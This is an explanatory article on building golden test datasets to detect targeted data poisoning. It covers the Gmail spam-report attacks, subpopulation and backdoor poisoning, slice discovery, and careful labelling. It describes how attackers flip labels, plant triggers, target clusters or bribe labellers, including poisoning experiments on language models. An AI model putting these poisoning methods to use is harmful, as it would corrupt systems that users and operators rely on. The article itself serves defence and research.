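# Golden datasets for detecting targeted data poisoning

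## What a golden dataset is and what it can reveal

A golden dataset is a small collection of examples with trusted answers, which a team uses to test each new version of a machine-learning model. For an email filter, the examples are messages, each labeled "spam" or "not spam". People check the answers by hand and keep the collection separate from the data that the model learns from. Each new version must handle the collection correctly before the team puts it into use. The test is ordinarily used for quality control, but it can also help reveal tampering with the training data. If someone has tampered with that data, the new version may do sharply worse than the old one on the examples that the tampering affects, and the team can then hold it back.

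Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a golden dataset as manually curated data that captures "ground truth", meaning what is actually the case. A team may keep several golden datasets, and one set may cover separate conditions, such as different lighting in photographs. Ultralytics' *Golden Dataset*, a glossary entry from a company that makes image-recognition software, describes the term as informal engineering vocabulary, and no standard specifies what a golden dataset must contain.

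### How it differs from other data

Developers usually divide their data into training, validation and test sets, often by splitting one pool at random. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the training data. Developers use the validation data along the way to choose settings and to decide which saved copy of the model to keep. They hold back the test data to score the final model.

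A golden dataset is test data that a team builds more carefully and keeps for longer than usual. Ultralytics calls it "a test set promoted to a long-lived, governed reference". The team chooses examples for coverage, so that the set includes enough rare but important cases, which a random split might leave out or include in only small numbers. More than one trained person labels each example, and an expert settles disagreements. No example or near-copy of one may appear in the training data, because a model can score well on material it has already seen without having learnt anything general. The set is frozen in numbered versions, so that the team can compare scores from March and June on the same examples.

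The separate origin of the labels probably matters most to a team worried about tampering. A random test split comes from the same pool as the training data. If an attacker has put wrong labels into that pool, some of them also end up in the test split, and a model that has learnt the wrong answers is marked correct for repeating them. Labels that the team produced and checked independently do not have this problem.

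### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. A spam filter, for example, learns rules from examples, so a person who can change enough of the examples can change the rules. The attacker may not need to break into a computer. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that conventional computer security keeps outsiders away, while people who build datasets often take data from them. Some gather it from anonymous web pages, and others accept it directly from users. According to *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, outsiders can also influence the data through crowdsourced labelling and the buttons users press to report bad content.

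The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists three deployed services that attackers poisoned or tried to poison: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all three cases, the attackers acted after a first version was running and counted on the model being updated with new data. A golden dataset suits that situation in one respect, because the updated model can be compared with an earlier version. But someone also needs time to run the test between training and release. Tay had no such pause because it learnt from its users in real time.

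What a golden dataset can show depends on what the attacker wants.

**Indiscriminate poisoning** makes the model worse in general. NIST calls it availability poisoning, because the aim is to make the system useless. An attacker might feed a mail filter "spam" full of everyday words until it throws away so much legitimate mail that people switch it off.

**Targeted poisoning** causes errors on chosen inputs while the rest keeps working. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, treated the difference between targeted and indiscriminate attacks as a matter of degree, and it helps to mark three points along the scale:

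- *A class.* A photo-sharing site uses a model to sort pictures into several categories, and after the poisoning the model no longer recognises gambling advertisements.
- *A subgroup.* The affected inputs share some feature without making up a whole category. In an example from *Security and Privacy*, a moderation model starts to remove posts with animal-welfare messages as violent, though they show no violence. The attack on VirusTotal was of about this size: it aimed at the classification of one family of ransomware.
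- *A single input.* Someone wants the site to take down one particular photograph, and poisons the training data so that the next version misjudges that photograph.

A **backdoor** is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. For example, a face-recognition lock with a backdoor might open for anybody wearing a certain pair of sunglasses and work normally for everyone else. NIST mentions sunglasses and earrings among the triggers that researchers have used against face-recognition systems. *Security and Privacy* also applies "back door" to the single-input case, while Goldblum and colleagues keep it for attacks that need a trigger when the model is in use, a clearer usage.

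Defenders can look for poisoning in several ways. *Data Poisoning Detection*, a short guide from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, mentions statistical searches for odd training examples, calculations of which training examples influenced the model most, and tests of the trained model for suspicious behaviour. A golden dataset is used for the last of these. A careful attacker can make poisoned examples look innocent, but with a golden dataset the team doesn't have to spot them among millions of others and only has to check whether the model's answers have changed. However, the team has already paid for the training by the time it runs the test, and it must have guessed beforehand roughly where the answers might change.

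### The Gmail case

Elie Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (May 2018) described the security use of golden datasets under their present name. The post followed a talk at the RSA security conference and drew on attacks that he and his colleagues had seen at Google.

Bursztein calls one of these attacks model skewing, in which the attacker pollutes the training data to shift the model's boundary between good and bad content. Gmail lets users correct the filter by reporting a message as "not spam". Some of the most advanced spammer groups abused this by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, while NIST dates the Gmail attacks to about the time of Tay, in 2016. There may have been earlier rounds, but Bursztein's dates for these four are more reliable because he was writing from inside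 Google a few months afterwards.

Bursztein recommends three measures against skewing:

1. Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses. A team can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight.
2. Compare the newly trained classifier with the previous one. In a "dark launch", for example, the new classifier runs on live traffic next to the old one without acting on its decisions. The team could also try it on a fraction of the traffic or run it on past data.
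3. Build a golden dataset that the classifier "must accurately predict in order to be launched into production". Ideally it holds a curated set of attacks and normal content, representative of what the system handles.

The second and third measures overlap, but he wants both because they have different limitations. Live traffic is vast and current, but it comes without trusted answers. A dark launch can show that the new filter lets through 3% more mail than the old one, but it cannot by itself show whether that mail was spam. The golden dataset has the answers but covers far less mail.

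The "normal content" in Bursztein's description is needed too, because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a set made up only of attacks. Attackers do push filters toward blocking too much. Bursztein describes a second kind of poisoning, feedback weaponization, in which people report legitimate content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge. The damage from such a campaign would show up in the filter's results on the normal examples.

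He does not say how large the set should be, how low an error rate must be to count as accurate, or whether a golden dataset caught any of the four Gmail attempts. The post is good evidence that the attacks were real and that an experienced practitioner recommended this defence, but it does not show how often the defence works.

The idea is at least twelve years older than Bursztein's post. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed "a special test set" for detecting whether someone had mis-trained an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. The set would contain several known intrusions, variants of them, and some random points similar to them. If the trained system missed a disproportionate number of the intrusions, that could indicate tampering. They described their section on defences as speculative and left its effectiveness to future research.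 They did not use the name "golden dataset", and no use of it in this security sense before Bursztein's post has come to light, though there may well be one, since the term is so informal. Bursztein adds the name and the requirement that a new model pass the test before it is released.

### Testing a new spam filter

Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every month on recent mail and user reports. The filter in service is the baseline model, and the newly trained one is the candidate model. During the past month, a group of fraudsters has used thousands of accounts to report fake invoices as "not spam".

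The team's golden dataset has 1,000 messages, divided into five named parts, or slices. The team runs both filters on the same frozen version of the set with the same settings and counts each filter's correct answers.

| Slice | Messages | Baseline correct | Candidate correct | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and work mail | 500 | 494 | 495 | +0.2 points |
| Newsletters and receipts | 200 | 190 | 194 | +2.0 points |
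| Advertising spam | 180 | 172 | 176 | +2.2 points |
| Password phishing | 100 | 94 | 96 | +2.0 points |
| Fake invoices | 20 | 19 | 7 | −60.0 points |
| Whole set | 1,000 | 969 | 968 | −0.1 points |

The bottom row shows the aggregate accuracy, the share of all examples that a model gets right, which has hardly changed. Each slice counts towards it in proportion to its size, so a fall of 60 points in a slice that makes up 2% of the set lowers the aggregate by only 1.2 points, and small gains in other slices have offset nearly all of that. A team that looked only at the aggregate would release this filter, even though the results for each slice clearly show the problem.

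The company then uses the comparison in a release gate, a rule that blocks the candidate unless it passes set tests. In a manufacturing example from Ultralytics, the gate blocks a model that detects defects in parts because it misses more small cracks than before, even though its overall score has improved. Here the gate blocks the candidate filter because it fails on the fake invoices. The baseline stays in service while someone reads the failed messages and examines the training data. If every slice had passed, the company would have released the candidate and kept monitoring it.

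Comparison with the previous version can miss an attacker who works slowly. Barreno and colleagues warned that gradual attacks may be difficult to detect, and a slice that loses two points a month may never fail a comparison with the month before. A fixed minimum for each slice, as Bursztein's wording suggests, guards against this gradual decline.

The result shows only that the candidate handles fake invoices much worse than the baseline did. Poisoning would explain that, but so would an honest labelling mistake or a fault in the software that prepares the data.

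### What the set must contain

The procedure works only if the golden dataset contains inputs that the poisoning affects, because otherwise the poisoning can't lower the score. Without the 20 fake invoices in the table, the baseline would classify 950 of 980 messages correctly (96.9%) and the candidate 961 (98.1%). The poisoned candidate would look better than the baseline and pass the gate.

Indiscriminate poisoning worsens a model's answers on all kinds of input, so nearly any sound test set will include some affected inputs, and NIST says that the usual performance figures normally reveal it. A golden dataset adds little here except reference answers that the attacker has not touched. Poisoning of a whole class is also fairly easy to catch if the set has enough examples of every class and the team scores each class separately.

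According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), an attack on a subset of the data is harder to detect because it affects only a small fraction of the test set. The team has to think of testing fake invoices before the release, but it does not need the fraudsters' own messages. NIST describes subpopulation attacks as generalising to all members of the targeted subgroup, so other fake invoices should reveal the damage too.

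If an attacker targets a single input, the defender does not know which one it is, and a set of 1,000 messages will almost never include it. The variants and similar points that Barreno and colleagues wanted in their test set could help, but only if the poisoning also affects inputs close to the target. An attacker who needs just one message to get through has good reason to keep that effect small.

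Attackers design backdoors to fail the condition. A backdoored filter gives its normal answer to every message without the trigger, which only the attacker knows. If no message in the golden dataset happens to contain the trigger, the backdoor should not change the filter's score.

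## Choosing the examples

A team with room for one or two thousand examples has to leave out most possible inputs. Someone who tampers with training data usually wants the model to make a few particular mistakes, so the team can start with examples that test for those.

### From attackers' goals to slices

The choice takes four steps:

1. List the errors that somebody would profit from. For each one, write down the kind of input, the right answer and the wrong answer that the attacker wants.
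2. Collect examples of each kind of input and make them a slice.
3. Add normal content, especially content that resembles the attacks, and attacks that the system has already faced.
4. Set the number of examples in each slice by the harm that an error would do, not by how common the input is.

Bursztein described false reports that label spam as legitimate and honest content as abusive, which suggest two entries for the list. His post adds a third, malicious programs that pass as harmless. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes work in which changing a small fraction of spam labels to "legitimate" made a filter much worse at catching spam. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), an attack on malware detectors succeeded on 92% of the chosen files on average, with one source of training labels. Existing defences, including some that discard the most suspicious 5% of training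 examples in each class, mostly failed to stop it, so a team can't rely on cleaning the training data.

For a mail filter, the list might begin like this:

| Who would gain | The error they want | Slice | Similar content with the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraudsters | Fake invoices reach the inbox | Fake invoices | Real invoices from small firms |
| Password thieves | False security warnings reach the inbox | Password phishing | Real security warnings |
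| A rival shop | A competitor's newsletters go to the spam folder | Newsletters from small shops | Advertising spam laid out as a newsletter |
| Political opponents | A campaign's mail goes to the spam folder | Campaign mail | Fraudulent appeals for donations |

The last column is there because a filter that blocks every message about a payment would also catch all the fake invoices.

If a model has more than two classes, the team should count the attacker's preferred wrong answer separately from other errors. A roadside sensor may mistake a truck for a bus, but a haulier who wants to use a road closed to heavy vehicles needs it to classify the truck as a car. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's intended inputs that get the answer the attacker wanted, which here is the share of trucks classified as cars.

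The fourth step calls for judgement. In the spam example, 500 of the 1,000 emails in the set were personal or work mail and only 20 were fake invoices. An advertisement in the inbox wastes a few seconds, but a fake invoice can cost a small firm thousands, so the team might include 150 fake invoices and 130 fewer ordinary emails. It shouldn't cut ordinary mail too far, because a filter that hides a job offer or a letter from a hospital also does harm.

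### The dilution rule

Rare inputs also need more room because a small slice has little effect on the aggregate, as with the fake invoices in the spam example. A short calculation gives the general rule. Suppose a set consists of slices that do not overlap. The first makes up a share *w*₁ of the set, and the model gets a share *a*₁ of it right; the second has *w*₂ and *a*₂, and so on. The aggregate accuracy *A* is the sum

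*A* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

If accuracy on one slice, with share *w*, falls by *d* while accuracy on the others stays the same, the aggregate falls by *w* × *d*, because only that slice's term in the sum changes. Since *d* can't exceed 100 points, the aggregate can't fall by more than *w*.

For example, a team has built a set of 2,000 street recordings from which a model has to recognise six kinds of vehicle. Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, and poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on them from 90% to 5%. The team could have built the set with the natural mix of vehicles or with equal numbers of each kind.

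| | Natural mix | Balanced over six classes |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks in the set | 54 | 333 |
| Trucks recognised before poisoning | about 49 | about 300 |
| Trucks recognised after poisoning | about 3 | about 17 |
| Fall in truck accuracy | 85 points | 85 points |
| Fall in aggregate accuracy | 2.3 points | 14.2 points |

Balancing makes the drop in the aggregate score about six times as large, but the truck score falls 85 points either way. A team that checks each slice separately therefore gains less from balancing, though having more truck examples does make the truck score steadier. Balancing also helps less as the number of slices grows. In a set with 100 equal slices, the aggregate falls by at most one point even if the score on one slice drops to zero.

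Overall accuracy on a balanced set does not estimate how well the model will do in service. To estimate that, the team can multiply each slice's accuracy by its share of real traffic and add up the results.

The rule assumes that results on the other slices stay the same, but in practice they may change. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) tested an image classifier that many participants train together, each on their own data. When 40% of the participants labelled their dogs as cats, the model's accuracy on dogs fell by about 69 points, to zero. Dogs were one of ten equal classes, so aggregate accuracy would have fallen by 6.9 points if the other classes had held steady. It fell by only 3.9, from 78.3% to 74.4%, so accuracy on the other classes must have improved.

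The improvement probably came mostly from cats. With 10% of the participants poisoning their data, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on dogs and rose by 3.0 on cats, while the other eight classes together gained 0.2. A model that has learnt to label dogs as cats also seems to recognise more real cats. A drop in one slice is therefore worth a closer look if accuracy has risen on the class that the model now confuses it with, and the team can see this only if it scores both.

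### The "Poisoned Acoustics" experiment

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, reports an extreme case of dilution. Dahme trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from Melbourne intersections that Parineh (2024) released as *MELAUDIS*. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme then changed the labels of 48 trucks in the training data to "car" and retrained the network with three random seeds. The poisoned network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, which the clean network had almost never done. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

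On these figures, a team that tracked only overall accuracy would have noticed nothing, while a team that also tested trucks separately would have seen the network recognise at most 4.3% of them. But the unchanged overall accuracy is hard to reconcile with the collapse of a class that the network used to recognise well. If the clean network got 90% of trucks right, the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points, unless gains in other classes offset the loss. Dahme calculates a possible loss of about 2.9 points and calls it smaller than the variation between training runs, but does not report how large that variation was.

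The preprint doesn't report the clean network's accuracy on trucks, so readers can't tell how far it fell after the attack. The clean network may already have been mistaking many trucks for buses or trams, in which case the attack partly replaced one wrong answer with another. Overall, the clean network scored 87.6%, only 3.2 points more than a program that always answered "car". A table of results for each class would show how far accuracy on trucks fell, but the preprint doesn't include one, although Dahme advises other teams to monitor these results after every training run.

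The experiment is also small. The single-author preprint tests one compact network, and the test set probably held only about 39 trucks, since a related test reports a success rate of 94.87%, which matches 37 out of 39. The 48 changed labels are 0.5% of all the recordings but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data. In the experiment with dogs and cats, poisoning by 20% to 30% of the participants lowered the class's score by 25 to 50 points, well short of a collapse. The difference may arise because cars outnumber trucks by about thirty to one in the recordings, and an uncertain network tends to predict "car". Another row of Dahme's results is harder to explain because it reports 192 changed truck labels, more than the number of trucks available for training.

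Dahme also presents the dilution rule as a proof that attacks on rare classes are invisible to anyone who monitors aggregate accuracy, whatever the model. The proof limits the fall in accuracy to the class's share of the training data, but teams measure accuracy on an evaluation set, so the limit should be the class's share of that set. The two shares are equal if the team splits one pool at random, as developers often do. A defender who builds a golden dataset chooses the share, and with six equal classes the limit rises from 2.7 points to 16.7. Either limit holds only if accuracy doesn't fall on any other class.

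In a second version of the attack, Dahme added a backdoor by placing a small patch in the images of the poisoned recordings that the network takes as input. The network misclassified trucks without the patch just as often as trucks with it. Dahme attributes this to having too few clean truck recordings left for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. If so, a slice of ordinary truck recordings would have caught this backdoor without containing the patch, but only because the attack made the network misclassify trucks in general.

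### Subgroups that no label marks

Dilution happens inside a slice too. If tankers make up a tenth of the truck slice and the model starts to miss all of them, truck accuracy falls by at most 10 points. An attacker can target such a subgroup, and the labels "truck" and "car" will not help the team find it.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced the name for such attacks in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker adds mislabelled examples that resemble one subgroup, so that the model also gets new members of the subgroup wrong. The researchers used separate test data to measure target damage (the rise in errors inside the subgroup) and collateral damage (the rise in errors everywhere else). An attacker who wants to stay hidden aims for high target damage with almost no collateral damage.

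Some of the attacks defined the subgroup by annotations such as age, race and education. One model predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and poisoning lowered its accuracy for Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. Another model classified gender from photographs of faces, and its accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. A team that scored these models by sex alone or by age alone would have seen smaller drops. It therefore helps to record several attributes for every golden example and to score some combinations of them, even though one example then belongs to several slices.

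Studies of medical models show why the attributes matter. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) poisoned the labels in chest X-ray data for groups of patients chosen by sex, age or both. The models got worse for the chosen group, but their overall performance did not change. The results for each group clearly showed the damage, although the paper's title calls the attacks undetectable. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports an experiment that gave false lung-cancer labels to growing shares of the patients of one sex. A measure of how unequally the model treated men and women rose from a low level to nearly 1. A hospital can compute such a measure only if its test scans come with the patient's sex.

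Jagielski and colleagues also attacked subgroups without using any annotations. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before producing its answer, and inputs that it processes similarly get similar lists. The researchers sorted these lists into 100 clusters and poisoned one cluster at a time, which usually worked better than targeting annotated groups. In the strongest attacks on the income model, the five worst-hit clusters lost 36.7 points on average, against 19.5 points for the five worst-hit annotated groups. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 126 poisoned images produced an error rate of 74% in one cluster, and the model did about as well as before on everything else. A cluster may consist of, say, small grey birds against the sky, which someone writing a list of slices is unlikely to think of.

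The researchers also proved that no algorithm can reliably prevent these attacks if the model treats each subgroup separately and predicts its most common label. If the data fall into *k* subgroups, at least one contains no more than 1/*k* of the examples. An attacker needs to add at most about as many wrongly labeled examples as that subgroup already has to match or outnumber the correct labels, and an algorithm has no way to identify which labels are false.

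The proof covers only defences that involve no human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a "diverse, carefully annotated validation dataset" as a possible way round it, which is very close to a golden dataset. People who check the answers by hand supply the information that the algorithm lacks. The researchers point out that these people also have to know which subgroups an attacker might choose. This is difficult when the subgroups are unnamed clusters.

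Researchers can't yet say in general which subgroups are easiest to poison, so a team can't reliably save space by including only those. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, estimated how many poisoned examples an attacker needs before a simple linear model gets half of a subgroup wrong, and found that the number varied widely. The best predictor was how closely a model that gets the subgroup wrong matches the normal model's fit to the clean training data, with a closer match meaning an easier attack. Descriptions that people can interpret, such as age or education, predicted the difficulty for some selected subgroups but did not generalise well.

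Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 poisoning experiments, mostly with neural networks, and found that larger models were more vulnerable. One subgroup consisted of 314 harmless internet comments about Buddhists. At the same strength of attack, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy on this subgroup and a larger one lost 82. The smallest annotated subgroups were hard to poison, with average losses of 4 and 9 points in two datasets. This is some reassurance for a team that can't include every tiny subgroup, but one that was safe with last year's model may not be safe with a larger one. Because vulnerability is so hard to predict, the harm an attack would do is a better basis for choosing examples.

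### Searching for weak slices automatically

Several research groups have built tools that look for subgroups on which a classifier does badly, without relying on annotations, a task called slice discovery. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes the usual steps. The tool turns each input into a list of numbers, often taken from inside the classifier under test. It may shorten the lists, then sorts them into clusters and ranks the clusters by how badly the classifier does on them. A person then looks through the worst clusters and tries to work out what the inputs in each one have in common.

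*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a weak slice as a subset of the data whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a set threshold. Its examples should also be similar enough for a person to interpret the slice. The method needs labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on, because a deep network fits its training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to cluster.

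Slice discovery can find features that the class labels don't cover. *Domino* (2022) uses the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible in the X-ray. The model does poorly on collapsed lungs without a drain and on normal lungs with one. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (2023) mentions skin-cancer detectors that fail on images with markings on the skin, and object recognisers whose accuracy depends on where in the world the photograph was taken.

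These faults are accidental, but the same tools could help a team build a golden dataset. The team can cluster recent inputs, whether or not the model gets them wrong, and look for clusters with no golden example. Unlike most attackers, it can use its own model to form the clusters, which is an advantage. When Jagielski and colleagues formed their CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network from the one under attack, the five worst-hit clusters lost about 16 points on average, compared with about 62 when they used the same kind of network. The size of the golden dataset limits how many clusters it can cover. A hundred clusters in a set of 2,000 leave an average of 20 examples each, and when the researchers tried 400 clusters, some did not appear in the test data at all.

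The team can also run slice discovery after training, on a larger pool of checked examples, to look for clusters on which the candidate model does much worse than the baseline. Someone still has to describe each cluster, and people can easily settle on the wrong description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested whether the clusters from two of the tools correspond to groups on which the model does badly, using random selections of misclassified images for comparison. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites that work to warn that a model that does badly on a cluster often does not do badly on the whole group the cluster seems to represent. In medicine, the clusters may also make little sense to clinicians, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026).

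The safest use of a discovered cluster is as a suggestion for a new slice. If a tool returns twenty misclassified invoices and most are in Polish, the team should collect a full range of Polish invoices, including ones the model gets right, and score the model on all of them. If the score is normal, the language was not the problem, and the team has to look for something else the twenty have in common.

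## Labelling the examples and checking that they are clean

Once the team has chosen its examples, it has to label them with more certainty than it needs for its training data. A model learns from all its training examples together, so a few stray wrong labels usually do little harm. In the golden dataset, each wrong label lowers the score of every model that gives the right answer. If the wrong label is the one an attacker wanted, it also raises the score of a poisoned model that repeats it.

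In the spam example, the old filter caught 19 of the 20 fake invoices and the poisoned one caught 7. Suppose the team had copied its labels from the user reports that the fraudsters manipulated, and so labelled all 20 invoices "not spam". The old filter would then score 1 out of 20 and the poisoned filter 13, so the release gate would show an improvement of 60 percentage points.

A smaller share of wrong labels makes the drop look smaller than it is. Suppose a task has two possible answers, a share *e* of the labels in a slice is wrong, and a model is right about a share *a* of the examples, whatever their labels. The model scores when it and the label are both right or both wrong:

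measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

The measured difference between two models is therefore 1 − 2*e* times the real one. With 10% of the labels wrong, a real drop of 60 points is measured as 48. With half of them wrong, the measured drop is zero, and with more than half wrong, the drop is measured as a gain.

### Collecting and labelling

The team can work through six steps:

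1. Draw examples from sources that the attacker could not write to, or from before the suspected exposure.
2. Record where each example came from.
3. Have at least two people label it independently, without seeing the model's answer.
4. Measure how often they agree, slice by slice.
5. Have an expert settle the disputes.
6. Remove examples that also occur in the training data.

A mail company could take trusted examples from messages sent to its own staff, or from an archive that predates the false reports. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a poisoning detector that starts from a small trusted sample, because systems that run on user data can often get only a little from reliable users. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that defences that learn from clean data typically need an amount equal to about 5% of the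 training set. A golden dataset of one or two thousand examples is usually smaller than that.

An old archive won't contain the latest scams, and the team may not know when a slow attack began. Some material written by attackers is also unavoidable, since only fraudsters send fake invoices. Using it is acceptable if the team labels the invoices itself and ignores the user reports.

For each example, the team should record the source, the date, who collected it and who labelled it. If a source later turns out to be compromised, the team can withdraw everything that came from it.

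An example's origin sometimes settles its label too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet, a 1,000-class collection long used to compare image-recognition models. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a species that looks almost identical to the American sidewinder. The team traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and corrected the label.

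Borrowing examples from a public test set saves work but brings in that set's errors. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two strong models gave the same answer. In six test sets derived from ImageNet, that answer differed from the set's own label 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as it differed from the corrected labels in ImageNet. They conclude that the derived sets inherit ImageNet's labelling errors and add to them.

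**Blind labelling.** People may lean towards an answer they are shown. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had online workers check doubtful ImageNet labels. The workers could choose the existing label, a label suggested by a program, both or neither. They accepted the program's label as the correction for 24.7% of a sample of images, while experts accepted it for 17.7% of the same images. The experts chose "neither" more often, but they also spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 for the workers, so the suggestion may not explain the whole difference.

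Showing labellers a model's suggestions may still be worthwhile. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult images where a language model disagreed with trained annotators. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. The researchers favour combining people and models, although they warn that suggestions may nudge the labellers. A team that suspects poisoning can have people label everything blind first and only then compare their answers with a model's. That model must not have learnt from the suspect data, or it could suggest the attacker's answer and labellers could accept it into the golden dataset.

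Two labellers can often agree by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. If each marks 300 of 1,000 messages as spam at random, they will agree on about 58% of them (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the labellers agree on 905 messages and chance agreement is 58%, kappa is (0.905 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.77. The team should also check agreement within each slice, because ten disagreements among 20 fake invoices hardly affect the overall figure.

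Even careful labellers disagree a good deal. The experts in Northcutt and colleagues' study initially agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest together. Disputes often come from unclear rules. Volkov and colleagues, for example, had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and they kept revising their guidelines as such questions came up. If the expert can't settle a case either, the team should leave the example out or accept more than one answer.

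The team can find exact duplicates by comparing files, and near-duplicates by comparing the lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each message. If the training data contains a correctly labelled copy of a golden example, the model may pass on that message but fail on similar ones. If an attacker has mislabelled the copy, the model may fail on that message alone, which would make the damage look wider than it is.

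### When labellers agree on a wrong answer

Suppose each labeller gets 5% of the messages wrong, independently of the others, and the only answers are "spam" and "not spam". Two labellers are both wrong with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. They disagree on 9.5% of the messages, which go to the expert. For 1,000 messages, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Wrong labels accepted without the expert | Messages sent to the expert |
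|---|---|---|
| One labeller decides | 50 | 0 |
| Two labellers must agree | 2.5 | 95 |
| Majority of three decides | about 7 | 0 |
| Three labellers must agree | about 0.1 | about 143 |

Taking the majority vote of three labellers lets through more wrong labels than requiring two to agree, because two mistaken labellers can outvote a correct third. The expert will make some mistakes too, but 95 messages are few enough for them to examine slowly.

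With more than two classes, labellers have to make the same mistake to agree on a wrong label. If there are six classes and errors are spread evenly over the five wrong ones, two labellers will agree on a wrong label for only 0.5 examples per 1,000. But in practice people make similar mistakes. As Northcutt and colleagues point out, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

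The calculation assumes that labellers make errors independently, so it fails when they share a bias. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 messages are fake invoices convincing enough that each labeller gets 80% of them wrong. If each labeller is wrong on only 1.9% of the other 960, each still makes about 50 errors in all. But two labellers now agree on about 26 wrong labels instead of 2.5, and nearly all of these are fake invoices. Adding a third labeller helps little, because all three will be wrong on about 20 messages. Volkov and colleagues note that majority voting reduces random errors but not biases that the annotators share. They cite work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten from untrained workers when the categories were hard to distinguish.

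Bribery has the same effect but is aimed at particular examples. If the fraudsters have bribed one of two labellers, the honest one will catch about 19 of the 20 fake invoices, and the expert will see a strange run of disputes in which the same person always takes the same side. If they have bribed both, all 20 labels will be wrong and the labellers will agree on every one. The team can make bribery harder by assigning messages at random to people from different employers. It can also mix in control examples whose answers it already knows.

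### Can people or programs pick out clean data?

Sometimes no source is trustworthy, and the team has to find clean examples in data that may be poisoned. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *META-SIFT* for defences that learn from a small trusted set. They first mixed poisoned examples into the trusted sets of five such defences.

| Defence and measure | Poison in the trusted set | With a clean set | With poison |
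|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD: telling backdoored models from clean ones (50 is guessing) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9 | 62.8 |
| I-BAU: attack success rate after removing a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: the same | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training on wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

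Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a dramatic loss with less than 1% poison, but only the I-BAU result strictly fits. MW-Net lost about nine points when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong. A golden dataset used only for scoring is less fragile than the Frequency Detector, because one bad example in 100 changes the score by at most one point, although in a slice of 20 it can change the score by up to five.

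The researchers then tested 48 human inspectors, recruited from three data-labelling companies, on 16 sets of 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Each set contained 100 poisoned images, and the attack used to make them differed from set to set. Three inspectors went through each set separately, looking at every image with its label and marking those that seemed tampered with or wrongly labelled.

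Inspectors missed an average of 8.3% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, and 10.8% when the attacker had changed both image and label. When the attacker had altered the image slightly and left a correct label, inspectors missed more than 86%, close to the roughly 90% they would have missed by guessing. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. If 10% of the images were poisoned before inspection, that share would fall to about 1% in the first case and only to about 9.5% in the last.

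These results are for single inspectors, so a second inspector should help catch wrong labels, but can't do much about changes that nobody can see. Some of the altered images would be harmless in a golden dataset because their labels are right, but others might do harm. In one kind of attack that Chen and colleagues describe, the attacker alters an image so that a network processes it much like a chosen image from another class. A healthy model may then misclassify the image while a model trained on such images classifies it correctly. Knowing where an image came from protects better against such changes than looking at it closely. The inspectors worked only with tiny photographs, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of higher resolution to future work.

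Automated methods did no better overall. The researchers used five to select the 100 most normal-looking images in each class. In one backdoor attack, a third of the images in the attacked class were poisoned, so a random selection would be 66.7% clean. The five selections were between 62% and 76% clean. In another attack, every image that one method chose from the attacked class was poisoned.

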